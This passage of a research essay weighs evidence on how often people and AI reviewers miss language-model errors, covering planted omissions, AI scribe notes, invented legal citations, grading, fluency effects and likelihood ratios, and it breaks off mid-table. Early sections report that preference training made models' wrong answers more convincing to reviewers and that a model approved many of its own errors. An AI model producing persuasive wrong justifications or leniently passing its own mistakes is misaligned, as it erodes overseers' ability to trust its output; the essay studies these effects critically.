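That particular fall is weak evidence, because the paper's figures for a single model differ by more than the figures before and after preference optimisation. After the last stage of training the figure recovered to 0.656, but the paper's other comparisons give 0.506 and 0.424 for the same finished model on the same benchmark.

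Preference optimisation had a smaller but steadier effect on the errors that reviewers had caught without the justification. With the justification, reviewers caught a smaller share of these errors after preference optimisation than before it. The share fell by two to six percentage points in all eight comparisons (two models on four benchmarks). Reviewers also accepted a larger share of the correct answers that they had wrongly rejected without the justification. This share rose in all eight comparisons, often by much more than six points. For OLMo2 on MATH500, it rose from 0.439 to 0.668.

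Preference optimisation seems to have made justifications more convincing whether or not the answer was right. The balanced score rose in six of the eight comparisons because the gains on right answers outweighed the losses on wrong ones. These results support the idea that training can make errors harder to catch, at least for small AI reviewers. However, the effect is modest, and Zhu and colleagues, unlike Wen and colleagues, did not limit the comparison to questions that the model got wrong both times.

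### Nineteen students

Zhu and colleagues compared their AI reviewers with 19 university students, using 40 answers to MATH500 problems, half of them wrong. Students first had to pass a test in which they judged a model's solutions and pointed out the errors in the wrong ones. Each then judged eight answers with justifications and eight without, taking at most four minutes per answer and using no paper or calculator. Their pay depended largely on accuracy.

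The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% of the time with them. The difference is about four verdicts out of 150 in each condition, so it could easily be chance. Both figures also combine verdicts on right and wrong answers, so neither is the rate at which students caught errors.

Half of the 40 answers were ones that an AI reviewer had misjudged when it saw no justification and had no room to reason. The students still did well on the whole set without justifications, so a person with a few minutes may catch an error that a small model misses when it can't reason first. When the AI reviewers could reason first, their accuracy without justifications rose from 55% to 85%, about the same as the students'.

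With justifications, agreement between AI reviewers and students was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This reasonably supports using AI reviewers to compare justifications in general. It supports the finding that strong models' errors are the hardest to catch much more weakly, because 40 answers are too few to compare people's catch rates across seven models.

### Missing steps and invented details

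The clearest evidence about which errors people miss comes from studies that plant errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 people online and showed each person one moral judgement that a model had made about a picture and a short text, along with the model's explanation. They left some explanations intact. In others, they removed a necessary step (an omission), made one part conflict with another (a contradiction) or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text (a hallucination). Participants said whether the explanation contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the judgement and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

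| Explanation | Flagged as containing an error | Error missed, with agreement or trust of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | n/a |
| Omission | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 14.5% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 13.0% |

Reviewers therefore missed about 61% of the omissions, roughly twice the rate for the other two kinds of error. The true miss rates may be higher, because reviewers also flagged 15.5% of the explanations that had nothing wrong with them. If they flagged the same share of the explanations whose flaws they hadn't noticed, they noticed about 28% of the omissions and 63% of the contradictions.

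A contradiction or an invented detail appears in the text, but a reader can notice an omission only by knowing what should have been there. The errors that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test were also all omissions. But some of the omissions in Park and colleagues' experiment may not have been errors in any useful sense. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention, and most ordinary explanations leave something out.

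Six AI models given the same task also found omissions hardest, catching 30–68% of them against 70–94% of contradictions. Their results depended heavily on the instructions, and they missed omissions partly because they weren't asked to look for them. The detection rate for omissions was 31% with a generic prompt and 79% with one that listed the possible kinds of error, with false alarms at 20% in both cases. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90% but produced false alarms on half of the clean explanations.

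Planted errors can show which kinds people miss, but not how common each kind is in practice. To estimate that, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the errors in explanations that six models wrote for 200 scenarios. Omissions were the most common kind for every model, appearing in roughly 56–68% of the explanations profiled. If 60% of natural errors were omissions and the rest were split evenly between the other two kinds, then at the catch rates in the table people would catch 51% of all errors, compared with 58% if the three kinds were equally common. Omissions would make up 74% of the errors they missed.

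That is good support for the claim that hard errors remain after review. The exact numbers are less certain because they combine people's catch rates for planted errors with a model's count of natural errors, and models are unreliable at spotting omissions. Moral judgements are also an unusual test because readers often have no independent way to check them.

Tone also affected how often participants flagged explanations. Park and colleagues gave each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone, and participants flagged 50.4% of the hedged ones, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement and reported trust hardly changed. Participants flagged flawed explanations 58% of the time on average, so these lower figures must include clean explanations too. Some of the drop could therefore reflect fewer false alarms, though Park and colleagues report that the effect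 was strongest for omissions.

### Are natural errors harder to catch?

Errors planted by an experimenter may be easier to notice than those a model makes by itself. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) offers a rare comparison of the two on the same questions, with a language model as the reviewer. The model checked answers to 1,929 questions, including its own wrong answers and three sets of planted ones: plausible alternatives written by GPT-4o, clearly wrong answers on the right topic, and answers to different questions.

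The study measured detection with d′ ("d-prime"), which expresses how well a reviewer separates right answers from wrong ones whatever their general readiness to say yes. A d′ of zero means no ability to tell them apart. It was 5.08 for the unrelated answers, 3.07 for the clearly wrong ones, 2.57 for the plausible ones and only 1.78 for the model's own errors. Under the usual assumption that the reviewer's impressions follow two normal curves of equal width,

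catch rate = Φ(d′ + Φ⁻¹(f)),

where f is the false alarm rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the false alarm rate is 5%, the catch rate would be about 82% for the plausible planted errors and 55% for the model's own.

In fact, the model was more lenient than that with its own answers. Under the same assumptions, its reported bias towards approval implies that it accepted about 60% of its own wrong answers and rejected only about 2% of its correct ones.

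This is a reason to treat catch rates for planted errors as optimistic until somebody has measured the rates for natural errors too. It doesn't prove that natural errors are always harder to catch, because a model checking its own work lacks the same facts it lacked when it answered, and a different reviewer might have them.

*Plausibility as Failure* tested human reviewers on errors that chatbots made on their own, though on a very small scale. Three evaluators, all members of the academic research team, rated answers from four chatbots to 23 prompts over three rounds. They tended to reward longer answers and those with more references, even when the references were irrelevant. In the last round they only had to report errors, and the prompts asked about things that did not exist. When asked about a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education", Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter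 but then listed changes anyway, drawn from other UNESCO documents, and none of the evaluators reported this.

The study reports individual cases without a miss rate, so it cannot show how often reviewers miss such errors. The evaluators also spent the first two rounds scoring qualities such as clarity and depth, which is a different task from looking for mistakes. But they were experienced researchers who knew what the experiment was about, so inattention by casual users can't fully explain why errors get missed.

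### An earlier test across 32 models

A 2024 study in *Nature* by Zhou and colleagues covered 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from the original GPT-3 family to GPT-4. It sorted their answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The last category included refusals, evasions and text that did not address the question.

Larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct answers and avoided fewer questions, but wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. By GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared. This matters for review because people are unlikely to mistake a refusal for a correct answer. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. If a reviewer misses 30% of each model's wrong answers, the number missed rises from 6 to 10.5, even though the errors are no harder to spot.

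In a separate test, paid online participants, mostly not experts, judged whether models' outputs were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues looked for levels of difficulty at which people rarely accepted a wrong answer. They found such levels only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are both simple to check, and found none for geography, science or tasks such as reformatting data. Participants could recognise the hard questions, but they didn't reject more answers as the questions became harder. The news site Futurism reported that participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of answers. That figure isn't limited to wrong answers they accepted.

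The test used natural errors and human judges, so it adds to the evidence that catch rates are uneven. It is weaker evidence on whether newer models make subtler mistakes, because its results are grouped by question difficulty, not by model.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in models the study had not covered, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes show that the problems still occurred, but not whether they had become rarer. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models to test more directly whether errors become harder to catch as accuracy improves, but they relied mainly on AI reviewers, whereas the *Nature* study used people.

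### Are a model's errors harder to catch than a person's?

None of these experiments gave the same reviewers both a person's errors and a model's errors on the same task, so they can't support the claim that models make more of the errors that reviewers miss. Research on software comes closer, but each study holds fixed or leaves out something necessary for that comparison.

Some studies compare the errors in model and human code without asking anyone to find them, so they don't show whose errors reviewers miss more often. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) used an automatic checker and found fewer bugs in the models' code overall, although on competition-level problems the models sometimes introduced structural faults absent from human solutions. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one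 analysis that found mistakes common to both kinds of code and another that found ten bug patterns different from those in human code.

Cihan (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, tested reviewers on both AI-written and human-written code. When given the problem descriptions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly classified 68.5% and 63.9% of 492 AI-written programs of varying correctness. They also judged 164 reference solutions from a standard benchmark. Because reference solutions are meant to be correct, they can show how often a reviewer raises a false alarm on human code, but not how often it misses a human error.

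Other experiments keep the code the same and change only what reviewers believe about its author. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) planted faults in Python code that people had written before AI coding tools became available, and told some reviewers that parts of it came from a language model. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two model-written fixes for each of four security flaws, then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two. Most participants ignored this, but there was a tendency to switch to the supposedly human fix. Reviewers who know who wrote the code may therefore treat identical errors differently, which would distort any comparison that left the author's identity visible.

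## Which model errors get past professionals?

The reviewers in those experiments were mostly students or volunteers recruited online. Doctors, judges, teachers and referees know more about the work they review and are accountable for what they approve. But they have to fit reviewing around other duties, and they have less reason to expect an error because most of what they check is fine.

### Notes that doctors sign

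An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then edits and signs. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device as long as a clinician reviews the summary.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited the kind of draft that doctors have to check. They ran 142 consultations, none involving a real patient, through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each error it reported. The errors they did not refute were in 177 notes (31.3%).

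Some of these errors could harm patients. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which might lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note halved a dose of paracetamol. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the panel was. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a fifth of the notes under different standards, the share with at least one error ranged from 28% to 97%. Omissions made up 23.1% of their findings, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits, partly because their panel dismissed omissions much more readily than inventions.

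They also gave two clinicians samples of the findings, mixed with candidates that the panel had discarded. One clinician upheld 20 of 21 findings and the other all 12, but between them they also upheld all 13 discarded candidates. Perhaps nearly everything they were shown was a real error, or perhaps clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. The design can't distinguish between these explanations.

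No doctor signed these notes, so the audit measured how often they contained errors but not how often doctors missed them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a study closer to ordinary practice. In 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for two months and rated 356 of their own drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented details in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

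These doctors had been in the room, an advantage few reviewers have, but their ratings include only what they noticed. A note counts as clean if the doctor overlooked its errors. Measuring the miss rate would require auditing the same notes before and after the doctors edited them.

The scribe's maker also recorded how much the doctors changed the drafts. They left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. They may have signed some of these without reading them, but the notes could also all have been good, since the doctors found no fault in 68% of the drafts they rated. The differences between doctors are stronger evidence that some checked less carefully than others. One changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%. Taste in prose must account for some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

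*For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a missing diagnosis is harder to catch than a misheard word, which often looks odd on the page. The doctor can supply the diagnosis only from memory, and may have seen several more patients by then.

### Wrong answers with a supporting citation

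Doctors also use language models to answer medical questions, and one experiment measured something close to how often they miss the models' errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recruited 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

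The cases that matter for review are the ones where the doctor and the assistant disagreed and one of them was right.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, assistant right: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, assistant wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

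Doctors who had just answered a question correctly almost always kept their answer when no source seemed to support the assistant's wrong one. When a source did seem to support it, they abandoned their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, even though they knew enough to catch the error.

The doctors weren't careless to rely on citations, which were generally a good guide. On questions that three doctors had rated, the assistant was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But relying on citations also led the doctors to accept the few wrong answers that the citations appeared to support.

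The bottom row of the table is based on only 48 decisions. The doctors who made the decisions also rated the citations, so the experiment doesn't establish that the citations changed their minds. A doctor who already suspected that the assistant was right may have rated its citations more favorably, despite instructions to judge the two separately.

Experiments with other kinds of AI show that professionals can abandon sound judgements even without a fluent explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell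 from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, asked 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses to rate how worrying intensive-care cases were. Misleading predictions similarly led them to misjudge routine cases that they handled easily without help.

Professionals don't always defer to AI, though. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, which can make agreement between doctor and machine seem more reassuring than it should.

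### Invented cases in court orders

In law, the best-known error is a citation to a case that does not exist. A lawyer who files one has failed to check it, but the opposing lawyer and the judge are also supposed to catch it. Several cases from Georgia show how all three can fail.

In many American state courts, judges ask one side's lawyer to draft the order that the judge will sign. This apparently happened in a Georgia divorce case, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The trial court denied a woman's request to reopen her divorce in an order that relied on two fictitious cases, which she pointed out on appeal. Judge Watkins (2025), writing for the state's Court of Appeals in *Shahid v. Esaam*, vacated the order and penalised the husband's lawyer.

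A year later, Berman (2026) wrote in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* that there was nothing new about courts signing such orders. Berman was discussing another Georgia ruling, in which a lawyer for the plaintiffs had drafted the faulty order.

Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that a prosecutor in a murder case misused AI and filed a brief that cited some non-existent cases and others that did not match its arguments. The trial court used the brief when it refused the defendant a new trial. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated that refusal and suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months.

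Errors in a draft order may be especially likely to get through, because the judge receives it as a finished ruling and may assume that the lawyer has checked the citations. These cases don't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many orders rest on invented cases or how many of a model's inventions lawyers remove before filing. In both *Shahid* and the murder case, the errors came to light only on appeal, when the losing side had a strong reason to check each authority.

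### Teachers and a suggested grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, which made the suggestion harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, which made it lenient. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

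The outcome was how far the teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by three points.

| Fair grade | Suggested grade | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

With the harsh grade, teachers who saw the AI label ended up further from the fair grade than those who didn't. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. With the lenient grade, the label made no significant difference.

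The paper focuses on the label, but the label's effect was small compared with the error that remained under either label. The error started at three points, and teachers were still off by about one and a half to two points on average. About half of them may have corrected the grade fully while the rest left it alone, or nearly all of them may have corrected it partly. The paper doesn't report the share of teachers who corrected the grade, so it gives no catch rate.

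Most teachers probably saw the error. A checklist beside the exercise marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so anyone could work out the fair grade. The researchers included it to separate reluctance to overrule an AI from difficulty in spotting its mistakes. Some teachers might also have thought the fair grade, a 2, was too discouraging, which would help explain why the lenient grades stayed further from the fair one.

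Their explanation for the reluctance is less convincing. They attribute it mainly to teachers' belief in the AI grader's ability, but they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithmic ones in both situations. They also asked about ability only after the teachers had graded. Because the labels were random, the results do show that reviewers can respond differently to the same wrong grade depending on who they think produced it.

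### References and theorems

Invented references in academic papers, like invented court cases, can get past professional reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences, contained at least two references that a language model had probably invented. An invented reference suggests that nobody, including the paper's own authors, opened every source on the list. It does not make the paper's results false, though, and a referee may reasonably spend the available time on the argument.

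It is less clear how often referees accept a false result because a model made it convincing. The best recent evidence about undetected errors in mathematics comes from using AI as the reviewer. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes a study in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. The model then searched for counterexamples, cases that satisfy a theorem's conditions but contradict its conclusion.

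It reported major errors, meaning that a central claim needed reworking, in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026. The papers' authors had missed these errors, so serious mistakes also get past experts who check their own work. The errors did not necessarily get past referees, since arXiv papers need not be peer reviewed.

In 137 papers from August and September 2026, the rate of major errors was only 1.5%, or two papers. At the earlier rate, there would have been about eight. Gehrunger thinks the rate probably fell because authors had begun running AI checks and fixing what they found before posting. He also mentions that more of the recent work is partly AI-generated, and that a model may find errors harder to spot in an AI-generated argument.

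Reported errors would drop in the same way whether the error rate fell, as in the first explanation, or the miss rate rose, as in the second. The first has some support from colleagues who told Gehrunger that they now check drafts this way, and he says it matches his own experience. To find out how much the second contributes, someone would need to check papers from both periods by a method, such as machine-checked proof, that does not rely on a similar model.

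AI reviewers also do well against good human referees. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared 134 reviews that well-paid experts wrote of 124 draft papers with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same drafts. Former journal editors and a model from another company judged the reviews blind, and both preferred the AI reviews by wide margins on every criterion. The AI reviews cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims only about a third as often as the human reviews.

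That last result is about how often reviewers make mistaken criticisms, which is closer to a false alarm rate than to a catch rate. A careful reviewer can score well on it and still overlook a fatal flaw. King and Worthington compared the quality of the reviews but did not measure whether the papers improved when authors acted on them. Their result makes it hard to defend expert review as the standard AI checking must reach, but it doesn't show how many of a paper's errors either kind of reviewer finds.

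### Errors that a lookup would expose

A quick search would have exposed many of the errors that professionals let through, not only the invented cases and references. Hospital records can show that a consultation took place by telephone. They can also show a patient's real name, where one of the scribes in the audit gave "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

Other errors get past a lookup. Some of the cases in the murder brief existed but did not support the argument, and a lawyer would have to read them to find that out. The doctors in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues had the cited sources in front of them and still judged that the sources supported some wrong answers. If the scribe leaves out a diagnosis that the doctor said aloud, a recording of the consultation would show the omission, but no database would.

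A counterexample to a false theorem may be very hard to find but easy to confirm. This makes false theorems a good target for AI review, because a person can check the counterexample without trusting the AI that found it.

If most of the errors that get through are invented citations, courts and journals can easily remove them by having someone look up every citation. Better lookups will not do much to catch citations that slightly misstate a real source, and those could come to make up most of the remaining errors.

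### The errors that someone caught

Publicly reported errors cannot show whether invented cases or misused real ones are more common, because they include only errors that somebody caught. An invented case is easy to catch and to prove, since no one can argue that it exists. Whether a real case supports an argument is often debatable, so a lawyer who overstates what one supports is less likely to end up in the news. Invented cases may therefore make up most of the known errors even if they are a small share of all errors.

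The number of known cases is no better as a guide to the total. If professionals review N pieces of work, with error rate e and miss rate m, then

errors caught = N · e · (1 − m), and errors missed = N · e · m.

The number of briefs caught citing invented cases can fall even as the number missed rises. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs in a year, 2% of them cite an invented case, and readers catch half of those. The courts then know of 100 bad briefs and have missed another 100. If the number of briefs doubles, the error rate stays at 2%, and busier readers catch only a fifth of the bad briefs, the courts know of 80 and have missed 320.

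Busier readers probably catch fewer errors. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had less time for each application after they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Software is a partial exception because faulty programs tend to fail in use. Those failures let Takerngsaksiri and colleagues count later fixes to accepted code. But the subtlest faults, such as a calculation that is slightly wrong every time, may never cause a failure that anyone notices.

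## What are good writing and a passed check worth as evidence?

Someone who receives a model's report often knows two encouraging things about it: it reads well, and a colleague has approved it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the amount by which each of these should raise their trust. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

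If the odds that a claim is true are 9 to 1, its probability is 90%. Evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false has a likelihood ratio of 2, and it raises the odds to 18 to 1, or about 95%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. So the value of evidence depends on how often it would have turned up if the claim were false.

### Why easy reading feels like truth

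Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in a statement its *processing fluency*. People tend to believe statements that are easy to take in, whatever made them easy. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews the experiments. In the classic one, from 1977, participants rated forty statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", from definitely false to definitely true. In a later session they rated a second set of forty, half of them repeated from the first, and judged the repeats more likely to be true, a result known as the *illusory truth effect*.

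Hearing a statement once can make it more believable later, even if people don't remember hearing it. In a 1992 experiment, researchers told participants that everything a male voice said was true and everything a female voice said was false, or the reverse. Later, participants were more likely to believe the statements they had heard labelled false than statements they had never heard. A statement can also seem truer without being repeated. People more often accepted "Osorno is in Chile" when it stood out sharply from the background of the screen, and they found proverbs truer when they rhymed.

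Reber and Unkelbach defend the habit of believing fluent statements. They argue that most of what people hear is true, because speakers mostly say what they believe and reference works contain few errors. If hearing a statement makes it fluent, then most fluent statements are true, and a person who believes them will be right more often than chance.

The calculation assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, which means a likelihood ratio of 1. The probability that a fluent statement is true is then just the share of true statements among all those the person has met. If that share is 90%, believing the fluent ones works well, but so would believing all of them. The defence supports trusting a generally truthful environment, but it doesn't show that fluency helps anyone pick out the true statements within it.

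A referee of the paper suggested a case in which fluency would do that. Suppose only one possible statement in a thousand is true, and people find a third of the true statements fluent but only a thousandth of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 333, so fluency raises the odds that a statement is true from 1:999 to about 1:3. Reber and Unkelbach also give reasons to expect some link between fluency and truth. The Great Pyramid has one true height and any number of false ones, so people should meet the true figure more often than any particular false one. True statements also fit together, and people find coherent material easier to process.

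Both reasons are about what a statement says, not how well it is written, and they hold whoever wrote it. A familiar figure in a model's report may therefore deserve some extra trust. But people seem unable to tell whether a statement is easy to read because its content is familiar or because the prose is smooth, so they can give the same trust to an unfamiliar figure in a smooth sentence.

### A writer who is always fluent

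Suppose 80% of a human author's correct reports read smoothly but only 40% of the wrong ones do, because people who don't understand a subject often write badly about it. Smooth prose then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If 90% of the author's reports are correct, about 95% of the smooth ones are.

Now suppose a language model writes smoothly 98% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The ratio is 98/98, or 1, so the odds that a smooth report is right stay at 9 to 1. A reader who still trusts smooth writing as much as before will expect about 5% of the smooth reports to be wrong, when 10% are.

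That reader should ignore the polish. A reader who has heard that models write convincing nonsense might instead count polish against a report and halve the odds that it is right. They would then expect 18% of the reports to be wrong, which is also a mistake. People do learn to treat fluency as a warning sign. In an experiment by Unkelbach that the 2010 paper describes, participants first saw statements they knew to be true or false, and all the false ones were in easily readable colours. Afterwards they were more likely to believe new statements that were hard to read, and the lesson carried over from colour to repetition. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* found that repeating information can make it seem more fake as well as more true.

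Fluency counts against a claim only if the author's wrong claims are fluent more often than the correct ones. Even then, the effect is small for a model that nearly always writes well. If 98% of its correct claims are fluent, then even if all its wrong ones are too, fluency lowers the odds that a claim is correct by only 2%. A rare clumsy passage can be much stronger evidence. If 2% of correct claims and 6% of wrong ones are clumsy, clumsiness cuts those odds to a third of what they were, while fluency raises them by only about 4%.

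Zhu and colleagues think preference training adds polish to right and wrong answers alike. That would push the ratio towards 1 but not below it, so it would not meet the condition.

In one of the reading experiments by Wen and colleagues, reviewers' approval may have been evidence that an answer was wrong, though the experiment concerned persuasive arguments, not fluency as such. After the model was trained, reviewers accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, and 58.5% of all their verdicts were mistaken. Unless more than 78% of the answers were wrong, these averages imply that reviewers accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. If half were wrong, reviewers accepted only about 48% of the right ones, giving their approval a likelihood ratio of about 0.74, where any value below 1 counts against an answer. However, this was the disputed experiment with truncated stories, a condition that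 a developer would try to avoid.

### Long explanations and confident ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from its explanation alone. They showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The multiple-choice questions came from school and professional subjects, and the short-answer questions came from trivia. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini, all now old.

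Most participants knew little about the subjects. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Their ratings therefore mostly reflect what the explanations conveyed.

The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence (the probability the model assigned to the answer, which users don't normally see) scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

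We can turn these scores into rough likelihood ratios by assuming that ratings of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width. If a rating counts as high when it is above the midpoint between their means, a high rating from a participant multiplies the odds that the answer is right by about 1.3, and high internal confidence multiplies them by a little over 2.

Participants scored slightly above 0.5, whereas they would have scored below it if the explanations of wrong answers had been more convincing than those of right ones. So for these models, the overall impression an explanation made, including its fluency, was still weak evidence of whether the answer was right.

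In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations' length and stated confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Each question appeared in every style across participants, so neither length nor tone indicated whether the answer was right, and both should have had a likelihood ratio of 1. But participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence. They were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (a score of 0.54) than with the bare statements (0.57).

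Length could be informative in ordinary use, where nobody assigns it at random. A model might write more when it has more information or when it is struggling, so the ratio could be above or below 1. It would have to be estimated from counts for that model and kind of task.

Stated confidence strongly affected participants' ratings, which were lowest when an explanation began "I am not sure" and highest when it began "I am sure". That is a sensible way to read those words, and it would help people judge answers if a model used them more accurately. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those ratings, participants separated right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the ordinary explanations.

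Their own multiple-choice answers didn't improve, though, because recognising a doubtful answer doesn't supply a better one. Zhu and colleagues found that wording calibrated to the model's confidence did not help their AI reviewers catch errors. So "I am sure" may be informative if a model's tone follows its accuracy, but the reader needs evidence that it does.

### When a model answers at all

A model can also show uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a firm that compares AI models, measures how often models guess instead. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so a model with a rate of 100% never declines.

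The guessing rate determines how strongly the mere presence of an answer suggests that it is right. The model answers every question it gets right, and it gives wrong answers to the rest at the guessing rate. Leaving partial answers aside, an answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of one divided by that rate. The rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and, for the two GPT-6.2 models, from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

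| Model | Guessing rate | Likelihood ratio of getting an answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 1.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 25 |

Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly, so the odds that it would get a given question right were slightly below even. When it gave an answer, the odds that the answer was right were about 23 to 1. For Gemini 4 Carbon, which got 58% of the questions right, those odds were between 12 and 13 to 1. Claude Opus 5.5 got more right than either, roughly 65% judging by its overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. But it also guessed much more often, so the odds that one of its answers was right were only about 3.8 to 1. About one in five of its answers was wrong, compared with one in 24 for Argon.

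Opus 5.5 may still be the better choice for someone who can easily check each answer, because it gives more correct ones, but Argon's answers are safer for someone who can't. These odds apply to a test from which the firm had removed the questions that models found too easy, so answers to everyday questions should be more reliable.

The ratio can change quickly from one model version to the next. On an older edition of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a guessing rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which raises the ratio from 1.1 to about 2. For Google's models, the ratio fell from 25 for Argon to 9 for Carbon, while accuracy rose by ten percentage points.

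### What a pass is worth

If a reviewer has a false alarm rate of f and a miss rate of m, the likelihood ratio of a pass is

(1 − f) / m.

Even a reviewer who never raises a false alarm has a ratio of only 1/m, where m is the miss rate, so fewer false alarms can't make up for a high miss rate. If the reviewer misses 80% of errors, the ratio can't exceed 1.25.

A rejection has a ratio of f / (1 − m). The two ratios for models A, B and C, the three invented models whose output one reviewer checked, are as follows.

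| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
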